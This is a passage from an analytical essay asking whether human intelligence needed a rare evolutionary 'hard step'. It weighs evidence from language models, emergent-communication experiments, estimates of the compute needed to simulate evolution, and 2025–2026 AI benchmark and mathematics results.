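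Neither failure suggests that the models lack something rare that humans have, because most people lose track by the second or third level of nesting, as the sentence about the rat, the cat and the dog showed. If Merge is a perfect operation in the human mind, other limits keep people from using it perfectly, and AI can reach a human level of language without doing better than they do.

### Acquiring a language and inventing one

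All these models learned from text that people wrote. Humans had already passed any hard step at language before they wrote it, so the models are evidence about how hard it is to acquire a language, which may be far easier than inventing one.

The observation selection effect applies here too. Anyone who trains a language model has a large body of text to train it on, whether language evolves on nearly every planet with ape-like animals or on only one in a trillion. The model's success therefore doesn't favor either possibility.

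Language models can handle nested sentences, and engineers found them within a few decades. This weakens the idea that language was rare because almost no learning system could handle such sentences. But the hard part may have been the first appearance of nested language among animals that had none to learn from.

Futrell and Mahowald discuss Philip Resnik's thought experiment about aliens who become fluent by reading everything people have ever written. Resnik uses it to ask why anyone should expect the aliens' brains to work like ours. The aliens' fluency also would not be evidence that they could have developed a language by themselves.

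People can create a language as well as copy one. From the late 1970s, deaf children who met at new schools in Nicaragua created a sign language with its own grammar, though no adult had taught them one. Their brains had evolved among speakers, so their achievement isn't evidence of how hard those brains were to evolve. It does set a standard for machines, but to test machines against it, researchers have to train them without human text.

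### Signals without human text

In a typical experiment, two artificial agents look at the same few pictures. One agent, the speaker, sends a symbol that means nothing at first, and the other, the listener, guesses which picture it refers to. Both get a reward when the guess is right, and over thousands of rounds they may settle on a code.

*Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues, 2026) made this more like human conversation. Its agents belonged to a population, took turns as speaker and listener, and could not see inside one another's networks. They started without words and converged on shared names for colours, faces and everyday scenes. The more widely a population agreed on its names, the easier its language was to learn, so a convention that had begun to spread had an advantage.

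Shared words therefore seem easy to invent, at least for agents designed to develop them. The researchers supplied the set of symbols, a reward for being understood and a tendency to imitate the speaker, whereas early humans had to evolve the equivalents. Each message was also a single symbol, so the messages could not have grammar.

Longer messages sometimes develop parts with separate meanings, which would make them easier to learn. If 100 objects come in ten colours and ten shapes, a learner has to memorise 100 words when each object has its own name, but only 20 when one word gives the colour and another the shape. *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (2026) cites a study in which new listeners picked up such codes more easily, although the codes did not help agents deal with unfamiliar objects. According to *Emergent Language as an Approach to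 Conscious AI* (2026), this structure appears only if the messages have room for separate parts and the networks are too small to memorise a name for everything.

These games have not produced anything close to human syntax. *The Grammar of Emergent Languages* (2020) found no interesting structure in messages of up to five symbols. Longer messages had more structure than random ones but far less than even simple human sentences. *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (2024) notes that invented codes can differ radically from human language or have no organisation. *Emergent Language*, a survey from the same year, lists about 130 studies of agents that started without human language, but only two papers that deal with syntax.

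Language models playing a similar game have done better. In *From Signals to Structure* (2026), they passed a code from one generation to the next, and signals that had each named a whole object gradually gained separate parts. But the models had already learned human language, so they may have learned from it to combine words.

The games are weak evidence that inventing syntax is extremely hard, because an agent that only has to point out a picture never needs to say who did what to whom, or what somebody else believes. *Why Are Parsing Actions for Understanding Message Hierarchies Not Random?* (2025) describes agents that grouped the symbols of a message at random and still understood one another surprisingly well. If the correct grouping brings so little benefit, agents are under almost no pressure to develop it.

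*Emergent Communication for Understanding Human Language Evolution* (2022) attributes some of the differences between the agents' codes and human languages to two ways the agents differ from people. They have no memory limits, and each agent only speaks or only listens. Toquebiau and colleagues use agents that both speak and listen, but the messages are single symbols, so the work can't show whether this helps with grammar.

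A better experiment would put agents in a world where they had to plan together, report things that others had not seen, and teach newcomers. If the agents repeatedly developed nested sentences without human text, that would be strong evidence that capable learners don't need extraordinary luck to invent them. But engineers who knew what language was like would have built the learners, so the experiment could not show how easily evolution produces such learners.

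### How much the inheritance matters

Language models inherit language from humans, so their fluency is almost no evidence about how easily a species without language could come to have it, which is what matters for judging how lucky human evolution was. The experiments on invented signals address that question more directly, and so far they have mostly produced vocabularies.

Even if language began with a trillion-to-one accident, an engineer has much less reason to worry about it, because the accident has already happened and a machine can use the text that now exists. Children also learn their first language rather than invent it, and people don't consider them less able for that reason.

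However, this reasoning has a gap, because people's writing records what they thought but leaves out much of the thinking. If the human brain has some rare ability that leaves little trace in text, a model could learn to imitate the results in familiar cases and fail in new ones. Imitation does sometimes require the ability itself. For example, a model can't reliably predict the last line of an unfamiliar sum unless it can add. But training a model only to predict text doesn't directly reward it for reasoning better than the people who wrote the text.

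Developers now also train models by trial and error on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts a mathematical problem many times, and the software strengthens whatever led to correct answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5 as systems trained this way. A checker can reward a correct proof that no person has written, so human text no longer limits what a model can learn.

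Trial and error also has a limit, similar to the one evolution faces. If a model solves a problem once in every 1,000 attempts, 1,000 attempts have about a 63% chance of including a success to learn from. If it solves the problem only once in a trillion attempts, a billion attempts have a 0.1% chance, so the model will almost certainly have no success to learn from. Trial and error can therefore work only if imitation has already brought the model fairly close to solving the problem.

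*Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) reports that large-scale reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards leads models to reason at greater length and makes them substantially better at complex problems. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) cites findings by Morris and colleagues that this training may add little new knowledge and mainly bring out abilities the model already had. If so, the models had already learned much of what they needed from text written by people, which is encouraging for the question of hard steps.

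The method is less useful where no program can tell a good answer from a bad one. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) says it works well in mathematics and coding but is difficult to extend to complex, open-ended tasks. An ability people use to choose what to investigate, for example, might leave few traces in their writing and be hard to check automatically. If AI still lacks an ability that human brains acquired by luck, it is more likely to be one of this kind than the ability to build a sentence.

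## How much could a hidden cognitive step add to the cost of AI, and what has AI progress already shown?

If human brains do have an ability that writing doesn't capture, and our ancestors got it by extraordinary luck, AI developers might have to search for an equivalent. We can estimate how much computing the search would take in the worst case, where developers repeat evolution on computers. We can then look at what AI systems already do to see which abilities developers still need to find.

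### The computing power needed to repeat evolution

Shulman and Bostrom estimated the number of neurons in the world from the number of insects. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time, and if each had the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, they would have 10^24 in total. Shulman and Bostrom multiplied this by ten to allow for birds, mammals, small crustaceans and other animals, which gives 10^25. Humans add little to the total, since before farming they had fewer than 10^18 neurons between them.

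Computer speed is measured in FLOPS, the number of arithmetic operations per second. A very simple model of a neuron needs about 1,000 FLOPS to run at the speed of a real one. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the computer would have to run a billion times faster than that, which requires

10^25 × 10^3 × 10^9 = 10^37 FLOPS

The most detailed neuron models that Shulman and Bostrom considered need about 10^10 FLOPS per neuron, which raises the total to 10^44 FLOPS. They give 10^31 as the low end of their range, but this seems to be about 1,000 times too small, because the simplest models they describe need 1 to 10 FLOPS per neuron, which makes the total at least 10^34.

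When they wrote, the fastest supercomputer reached 10^16 FLOPS, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. At that rate, reaching 10^37 FLOPS would take about 140 years. Ten million AI chips at 10^15 FLOPS each would provide 10^22 FLOPS and take 10^15 years to repeat evolution once, about 70,000 times the age of the universe.

Avoiding natural selection's inefficiencies could reduce the computation needed by a factor of between 10^5 and 10^25. That would leave a requirement somewhere between 10^32 FLOPS, which is still far out of reach, and 10^12 FLOPS, which a laptop can provide. Shulman and Bostrom also point out that testing what an animal can do may take far less computation than simulating its brain for a lifetime, but their estimate leaves out the animals' bodies and surroundings.

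In a 2020 draft report on AI timelines, Ajeya Cotra made a similar estimate, which she called the evolution anchor. She estimated that our ancestors' nervous systems performed about 10^41 operations (FLOP). Running Shulman and Bostrom's 10^37 FLOPS for a year comes to about 3 × 10^44 FLOP, a few thousand times as much. Cotra gave this anchor only 10% of the weight in her forecast and treated it as close to an upper limit, which is right only if a single history like Earth's would usually produce intelligence.

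### How much a hard step multiplies the cost

If only one planet in 10^k gets past some step, a blind search that includes the step will need about 10^k attempts on average, and three times as many for a 95% chance of success. A trillion-to-one step could therefore raise the computing requirement from 10^37 FLOPS to 10^49. Steps before the search's starting point add nothing, so a search that starts with simulated animals that already have neurons does not have to repeat the origin of the first cell, however rare that was.

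Even steps within the search could multiply the cost by at most 10^k, because a computer can save its progress. Suppose engineers save the simulation when it reaches animals like our last common ancestor with chimpanzees. If the next step fails, they can restart from those apes instead of from worms.

Shulman and Bostrom did not work out how much this would save, but their figures allow a rough estimate. Suppose one attempt simulates a million apes, with 30 billion neurons each, evolving for 10 million years. That is 3 × 10^23 neuron-years, where one neuron-year is a single neuron simulated for a year. The whole history is 10^25 neurons for a billion years, or 10^34 neuron-years, about 30 billion times as much. Repeated attempts at the last step would therefore take less computation than simulating the whole history once, unless each attempt's chance of success is below about one in 30 billion.

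The table shows the average total cost, counting one whole history as 1. The middle column assumes that each history allows one attempt.

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Cost when starting from the first nervous systems each time | Cost when restarting from saved apes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One in 1,000 | 1,000 | Barely above 1 |
| One in a billion | A billion | 1.03 |
| One in 30 billion | 30 billion | About 2 |
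| One in a trillion | A trillion | About 31 |
| One in 10^15 | 10^15 | About 30,000 |

These odds are for one attempt and may differ from the odds for a planet. A billion years allows 100 attempts of this length. If the step would ever occur on one in a trillion planets with such apes, the chance per attempt is about one in 10^14, and the search takes about 3,000 histories. That is a large number, but it is 300 million times smaller than a trillion.

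The calculation assumes that every neuron takes the same amount of computation to simulate. Ape neurons may have more connections than insect neurons, and if they take 100 times as much computation, the last step starts to dominate the total when its chance of success per attempt is about one in 300 million. The calculation also assumes that the apes can evolve without simulated rivals or prey, that they have everything the step requires, and that the engineers would notice if the step occurred. Even then, one attempt would take ten million chips about 30,000 years, which is short only in comparison with simulating the rest of evolution.

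Saving helps much less if the lucky step came early, as it would have if our wormlike ancestor had the unusually extensible neurons that Shulman suggested. An engineer might not be able to tell which of two simulated worms had the lucky design until their descendants had evolved for hundreds of millions of years, so the search could require nearly the full 10^k histories.

Shulman and Bostrom accept that human engineers could get stuck in dead ends too, although people are better than evolution at switching to a new approach.

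### AI developers do not search blindly

These figures apply only to attempts to repeat evolution. Developers of language models use gradient descent instead, and the largest training runs of 2025 used roughly 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP. Even a run of 10^29 FLOP would use only a trillionth of Cotra's figure. Developers need less compute partly because they train on human text, which contains results of evolution and culture that they don't have to reproduce.

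Ordinary research could still need a lot of computation to find a rare design. Suppose researchers had to try learning methods at random, and a small test of each took 10^20 FLOP. With ten million chips, they could run about 3 billion tests a year. If one method in a billion worked, they would find it in about four months on average, but if only one in a trillion did, it would take about 300 years. If a good method's advantage appeared only in large networks, each test might take 10^24 FLOP, and finding even a one-in-a-billion method would take more than 3,000 years.

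Real researchers learn from partial successes, so they should do much better than random search. But if an ability depended on a rare design, and nearly right designs showed no sign of being close, we would expect progress on it to stall even as developers spent more. We can check whether this has happened.

### What AI could do in late 2026

METR, which evaluates AI models, measures progress with time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours, or more than three working days. The figure was about one hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 it was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

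The trend in METR's AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data and found that plausible errors in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. However, each doubling of task length may not add the same amount of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length, so the recent gains are more impressive than some of the earlier ones.

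The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported scores of 41.3% for the model of that name, 17.9% for its predecessor and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

AI has also solved famous problems in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. They also proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best answer to many difficult problems. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said its proof uses a completely new construction. A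 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November.

AI systems do less well on everyday work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours but failed 75% of the complex coding tasks involved in running trained models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates of the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time with results from real work. The estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. As Naam discusses, some of the real tasks may have been impossible for anyone, but the gap is too large to ignore.

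One reason for the gap is that METR chose tasks that are easy to score. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that most involve software, come with clear instructions, and can be marked by a program. Real work often depends on other people and has no clear test of success. Performance is also uneven within the tests. On tasks close to its time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, GPT-5, a 2025 model, succeeded every time on a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

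### Barriers that AI has already passed

We can now rule out several candidate steps as barriers for engineers, though we can't tell whether evolving them required luck. AI developers have working substitutes for whatever lets large brains learn and whatever lets people understand nested sentences.

Relational reasoning, which Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli thought only people had, belongs on the same list. Proofs in advanced mathematics depend on it throughout, and on noticing when two very different problems have the same structure. Whatever made this ability possible in our ancestors, AI systems now have something that serves the same purpose well enough to solve problems that expert mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

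The same is true of following a long line of thought. Shulman suggested that attention and persistence might explain part of the difference between people and apes. A model that completes tasks lasting several working days has to keep track of a goal, notice mistakes and change its plan. A developer needs only the result, though the model may do this quite differently from a person.

The case that inventing new ideas is a barrier for AI has also weakened. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is strong evidence that models trained on human text can do more than recombine existing ideas in mathematics, where a program can check each attempt. It is weaker evidence about fields where nobody can quickly tell a good idea from a bad one.

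Luck is a poor explanation for these successes. If only one in a trillion learning methods could produce such abilities, researchers who tried a million methods at random would have had about a one in a million chance of finding one. Hints from the brain and earlier successes improved researchers' odds, but only because partly correct ideas led towards better ones.

### Learning on the job and from few examples

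A new employee may be slow at first but much better after six months on a project. Language models usually learn little in this way, because their weights stay fixed after training. They can keep notes or reread earlier work, but this doesn't build skill the way months of practice do. Time horizons don't reflect much of this weakness, because they compare models with people who are also new to the project. METR says its two-hour tasks are ones a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

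Models also need far more examples than people do. Shulman told Patel in 2023 that part of the difference could come from teaching. Schools teach subjects in a sensible order and set exercises that practise the right skills, while developers had mostly trained models on whatever text they could collect. He expected models to start creating their own exercises. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, had already learned Go without human games by playing against itself, so its opponent was always at the right level.

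If either weakness reflects a hard step, the step was probably early. Crows and octopuses learn throughout their lives and need far less training data than language models, so a lucky change in the human lineage can't explain these abilities. Either fast learning evolved separately in several lineages, which would mean it was not a hard step, or we and they inherited an unusually good mechanism from a common ancestor. People learn some things much faster than crows, but much of that advantage comes from language, since one sentence can replace a hundred trials.

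Judgement about what to investigate is a better candidate for something that evolved late. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company's agents can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, but people still choose the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

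However, these are also the abilities that developers find hardest to reward. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up around the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, and warns that the gain may be smaller where answers are hard to check. So we would expect AI to lag in judgement even if judgement did not depend on a rare design. AI's judgement is also improving. Newsroom America reports that METR rated the best models "clearly below the bar" at designing tests a year earlier, and newer ones "borderline above the bar".

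### How to read a remaining weakness

A weakness in AI raises the probability of a hard step only to the extent that we would have expected developers to fix it by now if there were no hard step. Suppose we start with a 20% probability that some ability needs a rare design, and that AI would certainly lack the ability if it did. If AI would have a 60% chance of lacking the ability even if no rare design were needed, because developers have only recently started work on it or have no good way to reward it, then finding the weakness raises our estimate to about 29%. If that chance were only 10%, because developers had tried hard for years with plenty of data, the estimate would rise to about 71%.

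AI's failure rate on the Remote Labor Index fell from 97.5% in October 2025 to below 60% about a year later. Developers were evidently able to supply part of what had been missing, so the earlier rate could have misled an observer who took it as a sign that AI lacked something essential for real work. AI won't necessarily go on to complete the remaining projects, since the easiest ones may have come first.

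Robots are still clumsier than animals, and language models lack many of our innate drives. These gaps are evidence of a hard step only if human-level AI needs what is missing and developers have seriously tried to supply it. Developers can also work around some weaknesses. Shulman told Patel that a model weaker than a person can still be useful if it is cheap enough to run thousands of times. It can compare many answers to a question, or search through far more possibilities than anyone could examine by hand.

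AI may also speed up the search for missing abilities. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from the redacted version of a METR investigation that AI has probably already doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. She adds that if such gains compound, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A single doubling could help a lot with weaknesses that need only ordinary research, but it would help little in the search for a very rare design, since it would cut the 300 years in the earlier example only to 150.

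A real barrier would show up as one ability that failed to improve through several generations of models, even as developers gave it more data, better rewards and much more computing power, while other abilities kept improving. The record so far does not show this pattern. The evidence would be stronger if researchers then copied some mechanism from the brain and the ability appeared. Even this would not prove that evolution had needed luck to find the mechanism, because evolution works with billions of animals and can easily find a step that a few thousand researchers struggle to find.
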